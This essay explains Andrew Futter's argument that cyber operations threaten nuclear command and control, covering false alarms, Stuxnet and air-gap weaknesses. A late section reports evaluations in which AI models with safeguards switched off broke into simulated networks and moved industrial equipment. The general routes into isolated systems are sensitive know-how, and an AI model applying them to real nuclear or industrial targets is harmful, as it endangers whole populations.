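# Andrew Futter's "Hacking the Bomb": the argument about cyber threats to nuclear weapons

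## What Futter argues, and the problem of controlling nuclear weapons

*Hacking the Bomb* is a 2018 book about what hacking and computerisation mean for the control of nuclear weapons. Its author, Andrew Futter, is a professor of international politics at the University of Leicester. According to Taheran in *December 2018 Books of Note* (2018), Futter makes two main points. The first is that advancing digital technology obliges governments to change how they think about, manage and control nuclear weapons. The second is that it would be very dangerous for states to come to treat one another's nuclear weapons as an ordinary target for hackers, which Futter calls a norm of "hacking the bomb".

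A reader can accept either point without the other. Nuclear planners may need to adapt to computers even if nobody ever hacks a missile, and hacking missiles may be reckless even if little else about nuclear strategy has changed.

Futter worked on missile defence before he turned to cyber threats. He took his doctorate at Birmingham and moved to Leicester in 2012. Many of the early publications on the University of Leicester's *Professor Andrew Futter* page concern American missile defences and advanced conventional weapons. Cyber operations were another non-nuclear technology that might upset relations between nuclear powers, and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council gave him a grant to study them.

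In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenage hacker breaks into a Pentagon computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *War Games redux?*, Futter (2015) asked how realistic this scenario had become for the United States and Russia, which between them had some 1,800 weapons ready to fire within minutes. He saw two dangers that call for opposite remedies. Outsiders might cause a launch by hacking or deception, which is a reason to take missiles off high alert. Each government might also hack the other's forces to disable them, which is a reason to keep missiles ready to fire, and Futter expected this second fear to outweigh the first.

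*Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter 2016), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, extended the inquiry to all nuclear-armed states and to espionage, crises and deterrence. In a footnote, Futter disapproved of American plans to use cyber attacks as part of missile defence. By 2018, the warning against such operations had become half of the thesis of *Hacking the Bomb*. Futter has since treated the whole subject as part of a larger one, the changing nuclear order that he calls the Third Nuclear Age. A book of that name is due out in late December 2026.

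### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people, sensors, computers and links that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. (Futter mostly uses "C2", for command and control, in his 2016 paper.) The American network is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (Fink, 2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Nobody designed them as a whole, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how different military services added to the network over decades, each for its own purpose.

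If someone fires missiles at the United States, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the engines within minutes of lift-off, and radars on the ground then track the missiles in mid-flight. The warning system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before it reports an attack to the president. The Pentagon calls this "dual phenomenology". The system uses two kinds of source because a fault or trick that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment.

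Officials then set up a conference between the president and senior advisers. The president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the advisers may advise the president, but they must then pass on and carry out the order. The order goes to missile silos, bombers and submarines as an Emergency Action Message, with codes that let the crews confirm where it came from. If an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground, aircraft can take over as flying command posts and relay orders to submarines. John Harvey, writing for the Nautilus Institute, adds another function, keeping control of any surviving forces.

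All of this may have to happen very fast, since an intercontinental missile can arrive from Russia in under thirty minutes. The people involved never see the attack itself and have to rely on computers for information about it.

Futter admits that data on accidents in the other nuclear-armed states is very limited, and he assumes that they have had accidents similar to the American ones. That is a reasonable guess, but his thesis about nuclear weapons in general still relies heavily on American evidence.

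### Always and never

The central difficulty of NC3, which is older than computer hacking, is that leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to go off otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma, and Futter builds on his account. Futter calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

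Feaver explained the stakes to the Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). If an adversary believes that a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in any crisis. So the system has to work with little time, and even after a devastating attack. But a single unauthorised detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation, so the system also has safeguards to prevent one. Sensors inside a warhead block detonation unless the warhead has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change expected in real use. Crews authenticate their orders. During the later Cold War, weapons near potential battlefields carried Permissive Action Links, electronic locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code.

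Protecting the ability to launch nuclear weapons can weaken safeguards against unauthorised use, and vice versa. Feaver gives the example of a president who grants field commanders advance authority to fire. This makes it much harder for an enemy to paralyse the arsenal by killing the leadership, but it also makes a confused or disobedient officer more likely to fire. Locks that require a code from the capital have the reverse problem. They stop a rogue crew from firing a weapon, but they also make it useless if the capital is destroyed before anyone sends the code.

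A state could achieve perfect negative control by taking the warheads off its missiles, dismantling them and locking the parts in different buildings. No state that relies on deterrence will do that, because it could not then retaliate in time. Weapons that are ready to fire need a signal that fires them and a test by which crews or machines recognise it. That test can reject a genuine order or accept a false one. Making a given test stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the trade-off gets worse as the time for checking shrinks. Futter concludes that nuclear weapons will never be invulnerable, least of all under launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to fire after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. An attacker can target either requirement, by disabling weapons or by helping to cause a launch.

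The dilemma shows that some gap in security must remain, but not how big it is. Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error at once, and Feaver told the senators that earlier generations had found ways to improve the system without making the dilemma worse. He particularly favoured spending on anything that gives a president more time to decide, so long as it doesn't leave the weapons unusable. Whether hackers could get through the remaining gap depends on the particular machines, codes and people, most of which are secret.

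Feaver said that past reviews of American command and control found some faulty hardware, but more often found problems with the rules and the people applying them. He described a recurring pattern in which senior commanders impose tight restrictions, and subordinates find that they can't do their jobs and invent work-arounds that their superiors don't know about or don't fully understand.

### What counts as "cyber"

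How much of this is a cyber problem depends on what "cyber" means, and there is no agreed definition. Futter sorts the existing ones by breadth. The narrowest covers computer network operations, meaning attacks and spying carried out through networks, including the internet. A wider one includes information warfare, such as deception and perhaps signal jamming. The broadest treats cyber as a condition of the whole era that affects every part of national security.

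Futter defines the cyber challenge broadly, as "all measures designed to attack, compromise, destroy, disrupt or exploit" activities that involve computers, networks, software and hardware, along with the people who use them. The definition covers a technician who plugs an infected drive into a machine and someone who secretly alters the data a commander relies on.

Futter's book also distinguishes operations from context, a distinction praised by a reviewer in *The Nonproliferation Review*. Operations are specific actions, such as planting malicious software in a warning computer. The context is that everyone now depends on digital systems. In lecture slides that share the book's title, *Hacking The Bomb*, Futter says that which tools can do what is clearly important, but he gives more weight to how the changed context alters the way people think about and manage nuclear weapons. A study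 of network attacks alone would miss some of these effects. For example, officers who wrongly suspect that their warning computer contains malware may distrust a true alarm, or rush a decision while they still have communications.

The broad definition is therefore useful, but it also creates problems, most clearly with software faults that nobody caused on purpose. In June 1980 a faulty processor twice produced false warnings of a massive nuclear attack at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles. No hacker was involved. Futter still counts bugs and badly written software as part of the cyber challenge, while conceding in a note that bugs are not "cyber attacks". Including them doesn't fit his definition, which covers only measures that someone designed to do harm. Taken literally, his classification also includes the physical destruction of a warning satellite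 or radar, which most people would call bombing.

There is a decent argument for counting bugs as part of the cyber threat. Hackers mostly get into systems through bugs, so an accidental failure and an attack often have the same cause. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's point that someone can often cause on purpose what can happen by accident. An officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm may also be unable to tell whether a broken chip or an intruder caused it, in which case the danger is the same.

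The 1980 alarms show that warning computers fail in frightening ways, but not that an outsider could have reached the processor or produced a warning that held up when checked against other sensors. Accidents and attacks also need different remedies. Careful testing and simpler machines reduce accidental faults, which a promise between governments not to hack each other would not prevent. Both accidents and attacks can support Futter's first point, about the changed context. His case against a norm of hacking the bomb needs evidence about deliberate operations, so a history of malfunctions supports it only indirectly.

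Futter himself seems to have been uneasy about how broadly "cyber" is used. In *'Cyber' semantics*, published the same year as the book, Futter (2018) proposed that security studies drop the term and return to the vocabulary computer scientists developed in the 1990s, arguing that its vagueness feeds hype and bad policy. New America's *The Word 'Cyber' Now Means Everything* (2017) similarly complained that a word once useful for raising awareness had become an obstacle to proposing solutions. It is a little awkward that Futter stretches the term in one publication and proposes dropping it in another, but the positions are compatible. The book covers everything that computers do to nuclear risk, and "cyber" was the available label. Readers therefore have to check whether each example involves a spy, a saboteur, a malfunction or only somebody's fear of one of these.

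### How much Futter says has changed

Futter's claims about novelty in the book are modest. In the 2016 paper he writes that cyber complicates the existing difficulties of nuclear command and strategy "rather than fundamentally transforming them". In the paper's conclusion, however, he writes that the cyber challenge "both exacerbates and transforms" them. He returns to the milder view in the slides, and it fits the rest of his argument better, since the always/never dilemma and false alarms long predate concerns about hacking.

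Futter does not think that cyber weapons will replace nuclear ones. Even a sophisticated cyber attack is very unlikely to do as much damage as one nuclear bomb. He cites the analyst Martin Libicki, who says that nuclear war creates firestorms while a successful information attack is more like a snowstorm. American officials had been warning since 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and a "cyber 9/11", warnings that Futter thought "probably over-hyped". His main example was Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It was the most advanced cyber weapon then publicly known, but it killed nobody, did limited damage and took experts years to perfect. He added that most attacks on nuclear-related systems were espionage or simple hacking.

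Futter limits these reassurances to the present with the phrases "at least not yet" and "at least for the moment". The Stuxnet argument depends on such operations staying slow and demanding, so it would no longer hold if the necessary expertise became quick and easy to obtain. The comparison with a nuclear explosion would still hold, because it concerns the weapons' effects rather than how hard they are to make.

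Futter argues that nuclear planners should rethink their approach even if cyber threats only make old problems somewhat worse, because many modest changes add up to an important shift in the conditions under which states manage their arsenals. This argument is loose, and he offers no measure of the total effect. The always/never dilemma supports his case better. Most computer systems can tolerate a slightly higher chance of error, but the tolerance for a false launch is practically zero. A government that begins to doubt whether its weapons will work may also change its behavior long before anyone has shown that they won't.

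## How a cyber operation could disable nuclear forces or help cause a launch

Futter's case that hackers could interfere with nuclear weapons starts from accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of "normal accidents" that small faults in a complicated enough system will sometimes combine in ways no designer foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Futter thinks nuclear command fits this description as well as anything does. Launch on warning leaves very little slack, and nobody can test the whole system without fighting a nuclear war.

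Futter also cites Neumann's remark that people can often cause on purpose what happens by accident. He adds that modernisation tends to introduce more of the bugs that hackers exploit, because new software does more jobs and connects more machines. The point about complexity is hard to dispute, but Neumann's remark needs more scrutiny because Futter relies on it to infer from past breakdowns that attackers could cause similar ones.

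### The near misses

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Missile crews across the United States went on alert. Someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to telephone the president when he learned that the alarm was false.

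Futter's paper misdates this alarm to October 1979. The documents in the archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* date it to 9 November, as does the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Futter writes that a technician accidentally loaded a war-game training tape onto the live computer at NORAD, while the archive points to routine testing of an overworked machine. Either way, simulated data reached the operational system. According to the foundation's entry, this lasted three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to become confident that no attack was under way.

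According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officials doubted the warning partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, and partly because the crews at the radar sites were not seeing any missiles when the warning centre contacted them.

A faulty processor caused the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980. The second was almost identical to the first, yet some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines, an aide reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

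Futter's most recent case is from October 2010, when a dislodged circuit card cut the US Air Force off from 50 intercontinental missiles. He repeats a suggestion that the missiles could have been open to an unauthorised launch during that time. But losing contact with a missile is mainly a failure of positive control. To fire one, an intruder would still have needed the codes and an order that passed the checks described earlier, which the loose card did not provide.

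An outsider may not have been able to cause any of these failures. To repeat the 1979 alarm deliberately, an attacker would have needed to get realistic data onto NORAD's live computer, which was easy for a technician in the building but would have been much harder for an outsider.

In another way, Neumann's remark understates the danger. Accidents happen at random, but an attacker can wait for a crisis, or corrupt two safeguards at once that would almost never fail together by chance. The record of accidents can therefore make a successful attack seem either more or less likely than it is.

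Even the record on accidents is hard to interpret. Futter cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who observed that the absence of any accidental nuclear war is surprising under Perrow's theory. The world may have been lucky, or the checks may work better than the theory predicts. In 1979 and 1980 somebody caught the error each time, which fits both explanations.

### Disabling and enabling attacks

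Futter divides attacks by what the attacker wants. A disabling attack is meant to stop nuclear weapons or their supporting systems from working, for example by sabotaging a component or cutting the communications that carry orders. An enabling attack is meant to cause a launch or explosion. The attacker might try to reach the launch controls directly, or could deceive the people in charge by making a warning system report an attack that isn't happening.

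Futter expects states mostly to attempt disabling attacks, and non-state actors, such as terrorists, mostly to attempt enabling ones. A government facing a nuclear-armed enemy would like the enemy's missiles not to work and has little to gain from setting them off, whereas a terrorist group might want a nuclear war between two states it hates. In his slides, Futter adds that states are better able to attack systems directly and to keep malicious software hidden for long periods. Terrorists would probably have to work indirectly, by spreading false information, and usually have far easier and cheaper ways to achieve their aims.

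So the people with the strongest motive to cause a launch are the least able to do it. That is reassuring, but an operation can have effects that nobody intended. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019), a paper by a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, lists a launch triggered by a fault in the intruder's own code as one possible path to nuclear war. A state that only wanted to disable a missile could, in principle, fire it by accident. A disabling attack can also frighten the target state into firing its weapons.

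### Spying first, launch last

Futter ranks the dangers by likelihood and severity. Espionage is by far the most likely. Sabotage that stops nuclear systems from working properly is less likely but more worrying. A cyber attack that helps cause a launch or explosion is the least likely but would be the worst.

His evidence for putting espionage first is a long list of cases. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator, found that a German hacker had broken into American military and research computers to look for information on nuclear weapons and missile defence. The hacker was working for the Soviet KGB. In 2008 malicious software got into classified American networks from an infected memory stick left in a car park. In 2011 an information-stealing program targeted contractors working on Britain's Trident submarines.

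Public cases are an imperfect basis for a ranking, since a government that found sabotage inside its nuclear command system would have strong reasons to hide it. The order is still plausible, because a saboteur generally has to spy first and many spies never go further. But this also means the categories overlap. Futter points out that intrusions with different purposes often look alike, and that spying can turn into sabotage without warning. A defender who finds an intruder may therefore be unable to tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage.

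Futter is less consistent about how likely the worse outcomes are. In the 2016 paper he writes of a "real growing likelihood" that hackers could initiate nuclear use or disable weapons. A few pages later he calls the direct threat of cyber sabotage limited, "at least for now". The second statement fits his evidence better, because none of his cases of successful sabotage involves a deployed nuclear weapon or its command system.

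### Stuxnet and the raid on Syria

The two cases that Futter relies on most are Stuxnet and Israel's bombing of a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007.

Stuxnet attacked the industrial control systems at the Natanz plant, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to enrich it. According to Futter, one version interfered with the valves that control the flow of gas, and a later one with the devices that set the centrifuges' speed. The plant's computers had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet's makers had to study the plant closely before they could attack it, and the damage may have delayed the Iranian programme only temporarily.

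Some of the story is less certain. Futter writes that the planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or incompetence, citing the journalist David Sanger, who quoted one of the operation's unnamed architects. Futter thinks the software probably came in on a USB drive carried by someone who didn't know it was infected, but he concedes in a note that it could have come in an infected email.

Stuxnet is good evidence that malicious software can get into an isolated nuclear facility and break equipment there, but it is much weaker evidence about what such software could do to NC3. A plant runs its centrifuges continuously for years, so a saboteur can do damage gradually, see what happens and try again. A saboteur who wants to stop a retaliatory strike needs everything to fail at one moment, perhaps years after the break-in, and cannot rehearse on the real target. An operation against centrifuges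 also partly succeeds even if some of them survive, whereas a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

Futter's sources establish that in the Syrian raid, Israeli F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealth aircraft, got past Syrian air defences unhindered and bombed the site at al-Kibar. The use of cyber operations is only reported. Press accounts describe a program called Suter that let the Israelis see what Syrian radars detected and take control of them. Futter says it remains unclear how it worked, and Lindsay also writes that Israel "reportedly" used cyber operations. Yet two pages after calling the use of Suter "alleged", Futter states that the raid "demonstrated the vulnerabilities of early warning and communications", which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports.

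If the reports are true, the case is closer to NC3 than Stuxnet is, because it involved sensors that commanders rely on. But blinding a radar to a few aircraft on one night is different from faking a missile attack that satellites and radars both confirm. The case shows how an attacker might hide something, which would help with a surprise strike but do little to provoke a launch.

Canopy Wing, a less famous case that Lindsay mentions, may be more relevant than either. This American Cold War programme combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage and were alarmed. The case shows that a state has seriously planned to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command, but not that the plan would have worked.

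### Air gaps and old machines

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from the internet and other unsecured networks. It prevents an attacker from connecting from another country, which is the easiest route in. But an attacker could still compromise the computer when people build it, write its software, repair it or transfer data to it.

Futter uses Britain's Trident submarines as an example. Officials told him that nobody could hack them because a submarine on patrol is underwater and not connected to any network. Futter replies that suppliers could introduce malicious software during construction, and that submarines regularly return to port for maintenance, when he understands that crews occasionally connect them to networks at the base. The code could lie dormant until needed. It wouldn't have to affect the missiles, because a failed navigation system or reactor would also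 make the submarine a much less effective deterrent.

The gap still makes the attack much harder. Code on a submerged submarine can't report back or receive new instructions, so whoever planted it would have to decide in advance what it should do and when. They also couldn't be sure it had survived the last round of maintenance.

Old equipment offers a similar kind of protection. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2013 that much of the nuclear command system was decades old, and that some of it used point-to-point wiring, which made an outside attack very difficult. A former official told Futter that Britain's nuclear firing chain was safe "precisely because it is so outdated". Futter therefore calls modernisation a double-edged sword, because it adds speed and new functions but also gives attackers new ways in.

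Old equipment is safer only in some respects. If it is simple and isolated, it protects against remote intruders, but its parts still break. Failed hardware caused both the 1980 alarms and the loss of contact in 2010. Old equipment connected to a modern network probably combines the weaknesses of old and new systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This means that age alone doesn't protect a system, although the warning concerns infrastructure in general, and a hard-wired launch circuit is a very different target.

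### Why two sensors may be no better than one

An invented example shows why shared weaknesses matter so much. Suppose that a warning system has two sensors, and that each gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same check with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, makes false alarms much rarer. With one check a minute, a single sensor would raise a false alarm about every 17 hours, but both would do so at the same time only about once in two years.

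Now suppose that both sensors send their data through one computer, and that an intruder in that computer can make both of them appear to report an attack. Call the chance that the intruder does so on any given check *c*. The probability of a false agreement is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 1/1,000,000.

If *c* is 1 in 100,000, the total is about 11 in a million, or eleven times the original figure. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to about 10 in a million, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared computer. When the intruder acts, the two sensors are certain to agree, so the second one offers no protection.

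The numbers are made up, but the 1979 alarm had the same structure. False data entered a central computer, which passed it to the rest of the network. The radar crews were useful because their information didn't depend on that computer. An attacker who wanted to produce a convincing false warning would have to deceive them too.

### Lindsay's objection

Lindsay accepts that NC3 has vulnerabilities but thinks people underrate how hard they are to exploit. He writes that the operational difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". An attacker would need long reconnaissance and experts on the enemy's particular weapons and networks. Commanders would want tests and rehearsals before they trusted the operation. The attacker would also have to predict how the enemy's staff would improvise when their systems began to fail. During the operation, the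 attacker would need a way to watch its progress and send new instructions. Lindsay regards these tasks as hard even for the NSA and the CIA, and notes that Stuxnet took years although its makers were "simply targeting the fuel cycle".

Defenders can make an attack harder still by duplicating sensors, links and weapons, so that no single failure is fatal, and by using different kinds of equipment, so that the same trick doesn't work everywhere. But duplicates are expensive and give staff more to process, and dissimilar machines are difficult to connect.

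This is a strong objection to the idea of a hacker quietly taking command of a missile force. It is weaker against cruder attacks, because an attacker who only wants to jam communications or make officers distrust their screens doesn't need lasting, covert control. The difficulty also depends on the target. Lindsay considers the most dangerous pairing to be a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a nuclear power with strong offensive skills, such as North Korea facing the United States. He thinks all the paths to nuclear war he describes are very unlikely, but that any added risk matters when the result could be a nuclear war.

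### Has AI made the expertise cheap?

In 2016, Futter offered reassurance partly because Stuxnet had required "many years and considerable expertise." As of late 2026, that premise looks much weaker for attacks on ordinary computer networks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them break into simulated company networks from start to finish. The hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), an article on a trade site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed an easier AISI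 test.

AI models may also be able to attack industrial equipment of the sort that Stuxnet attacked. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in its own isolated laboratory, using real industrial controls. The models completed all eight tasks they were set. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, and they made physical equipment move.

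Criminals and states already use such tools. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. It also found that their activity was noisy, and therefore easy to detect, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

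None of this evidence comes from a nuclear system. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its test, and the test network was small, with no security team to respond. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. NC3 also differs from these targets because much of it is secret, custom-built and cut off from the internet. An AI model can search software for flaws very quickly, but somebody still has to obtain the software, get the finished code across an air gap and convince a commander that the code will work the first time. An intruder who had to stay hidden for years would also have a serious problem if the model left traces, even ones that a company's security team might miss.

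On this evidence, part of Futter's premise no longer holds. Finding flaws and moving through an unfamiliar network no longer require a rare team and years of work. Intelligence on a secret target, physical access and good grounds for confidence in the result are still hard to get, and Lindsay's objection rests mostly on those.

Suppliers, laboratories and contractors that use ordinary networks will probably be the first nuclear-related targets to suffer. Spies have long favoured them, and a saboteur could use them to plant hidden code in a submarine or a warning computer. The NCSC also expects that openly downloadable models will match the capabilities in AISI's test during 2027. That would help the non-state groups that Futter thinks are most likely to want a launch, though causing one would take far more capability than breaking into a contractor's network.

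## Why cyber operations could make crises and deterrence less stable

Futter thinks hackers could make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous even if they never disable or launch a weapon. His 2016 RUSI paper describes five ways this could happen, building on a list by the political scientist Stephen Cimbala.

### Five effects on a crisis

The simplest effect is damage to communications. Attackers might cut the links that carry orders, or flood a network with so much traffic that messages can't get through. Commanders would find it harder to direct their forces and would trust their remaining equipment less. Futter quotes the security writers Peter Singer and Allan Friedman, who think that if even a small share of attacks succeeded, people would doubt anything that comes from a computer.

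Second, cyber operations could pressure leaders to act sooner. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their missiles may want to fire them while they still can. Cimbala imagines a state that notices "a sudden burst of holes" in its warning and response systems and strikes first instead of waiting to absorb an attack and retaliate.

Third, cyber operations make it harder for governments to send and read signals. In a crisis, governments move troops or put bombers on alert partly to show how far they are prepared to go. A former British official told Futter that losing the ability to signal clearly could be one of the biggest problems cyber operations create for crisis management. Leaders who fear that hackers will disable their forces may also spend less time looking for alternatives to military action. Futter worries that the steps between conventional fighting and nuclear use would become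 fewer, or at least less clear.

Fourth, cyber operations could give states false beliefs about their enemies. Hackers might fake a missile warning, or a third party might attack one side and make it look like the other's work. Last, cyber operations could make states more afraid of a surprise attack. Futter thinks "mutually unassured destruction" could begin if states stop believing that they can always retaliate.

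All five are plausible, but Futter has little evidence of how often they would occur. He cites a 2013 Israeli wargame in which a regional conflict involving cyber attacks brought the United States and Russia to the brink of war. One game can show that leaders might escalate this way, but not that they usually would. Doubt might also make crises more stable, since a leader who isn't sure the missiles will work has a reason to avoid a nuclear war.

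### The cyber-nuclear security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to feel safer make another state feel less safe. Suppose one nuclear power fears a surprise attack and breaks into a rival's command network, only to learn of the rival's plans early. The rival finds the code and can't tell whether it was put there to read messages or to block a launch. It disperses its missiles and allows local commanders to fire if they lose touch with the capital. The first state sees missiles moving and concludes that an attack is coming, so war is now more likely even though both governments acted defensively.

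Futter thinks this is most likely to happen between the United States and China. He cites reports that China uses some of the same command links for its nuclear and conventional forces, so an American cyber attack on conventional missiles could look like an attack on the nuclear ones. That might lead Beijing to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia and the United States have many more nuclear weapons than China, and each keeps several hundred intercontinental missiles on high alert. Futter claims only that the next crisis would be harder to end peacefully, not that it must get out of control.

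### What thirty minutes allows

Doubt does more harm when leaders have less time to resolve it. Under launch on warning, they have at most a missile's flight time, about 30 minutes.

Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies estimates that the American launch procedure for land-based missiles takes two minutes, while *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) puts it at five or more. The missiles then have to get clear of the incoming explosions. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive in 2019, estimated that they would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, so the order has to go out by about minute 23.

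Radar detects missiles later than satellites do. America's first missile-warning radars gave fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. That figure is old, but it is enough for a rough timeline.

| Minutes after launch | Both kinds of sensor work | Satellites disabled | Radar disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few | Satellites report an attack | No warning | Satellites report an attack |
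| 15 | Radar confirms it | Radar gives the first warning | No confirmation |
| 23 | Last useful launch order | Last useful launch order | Last useful launch order |
| 30 | Impact | Impact | Impact |

Even when everything works, the president has only eight minutes after the radar's confirmation to give a useful launch order, and officers need some of that time to assess the data and brief the president. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that this leaves the president two to three minutes at best. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, put the figure at roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and Brown quotes an upper limit of twelve.

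If hackers disable the satellites, officers have to do all their work in those eight minutes, with no second source to check the radar against. If hackers disable the radar instead, the warning still comes early, but the next independent evidence would come only at minute 30, from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In both cases the president must either fire on evidence from one kind of sensor or give up the chance to launch the land-based missiles before impact.

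Using the invented figures in the previous section, a government that accepted a warning from a single sensor would get a thousand times as many false alarms. If it requires two sensors to agree, it gets no confirmed warning while one is down. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes a milder form of this problem in the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Software that requires several of them to agree produces fewer false reports but misses more real events.

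American operators know about this trade-off. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 manual for missile-warning crews, which states that no setting can eliminate false reports. The manual allows more false alarms in return for speed when crews are watching for shorter-range missiles in regional wars. Neighbouring nuclear states such as India and Pakistan would face the same choice, but with nuclear weapons involved.

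Russian leaders have less time to decide than American ones. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian radars would give seven to eight minutes' warning of missiles from American submarines. If Russian missiles took as long as Minuteman to launch and climb, leaders would have almost no time left to decide.

However, the deadline is partly a choice. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike, and submarines at sea can fire later. They propose that a president should be able to order a delayed strike. It would go ahead even if the president died, but the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. An attacker might fake a warning and then cut communications to prevent the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues reply that other ways of sending the message would still exist, because a false alarm involves no real explosions.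 The timeline therefore supports Futter most strongly where a state believes that it must fire before impact, since a state that trusts its submarines can wait.

### Disabling missiles before launch

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side trusting its own ability to retaliate. Left-of-launch operations, which try to disable a missile before anyone fires it, weaken that trust. They also make the distinction between deterring a war and preparing to fight one less clear.

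American officials had good reasons to want plans to disable missiles before launch. Interceptors are expensive, and the United States will never have enough to stop every missile. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2016 that disabling missiles before launch would reduce the burden on interceptors. Admiral Archer Macy, who had run a joint missile-defence organisation, said, "We cannot simply play catch." The plans seemed to be aimed at limited threats from smaller states and non-state groups, which deterrence might not restrain. Using code to stop a missile on its launcher may also avoid the deaths that bombing it could cause.

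Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, argues that such attacks are hard to call defensive. A defender fires an interceptor only after a missile is launched. A cyberattack would have to come before the launch, and would probably require breaking into the enemy's systems before the war began. The target could therefore mistake ordinary spying for preparation for an attack.

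Futter adds that cyber weapons are harder for other governments to assess than missile defences. China and Russia can count American interceptors and work out that their missiles would overwhelm them, but they can't tell what American hackers have planted in their systems, and Washington can't easily prove that it has planted nothing. Futter thinks it highly unlikely that the United States could or would disarm either country this way, but he expects both to plan for the possibility. That would give Russia another reason to keep its missiles on high alert and China another reason to build more. Other states would also develop the same techniques, perhaps for use against American weapons.

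China appears to have moved towards firing on warning. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes plans for a counterstrike based on early warning and cites a Pentagon assessment that China has large warning radars and infrared satellites. This fits Futter's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because China's worries about American interceptors and precision missiles could also explain the shift.

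Futter's objection is strongest against routine break-ins into Russian or Chinese nuclear systems. It is weaker against an operation aimed at a small state's missiles, where the harm depends on what Russia and China conclude from it. But the United States would struggle to reassure them without revealing how the operation works, which would let the target defend against it.

### Nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack

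In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that nuclear weapons should help deter the worst cyber attacks. Two former American officials, Richard Clarke and Steven Andreasen, objected in the Washington Post to threatening nuclear retaliation. They wanted to rely on defences, non-nuclear retaliation and diplomacy, and feared that Russia and China would make the same threat. Timothy Farnsworth, writing for the blog Arms Control Now, thought the threat would be disproportionate and that adversaries wouldn't believe it. He also warned that it would give other states a new reason to acquire nuclear weapons.

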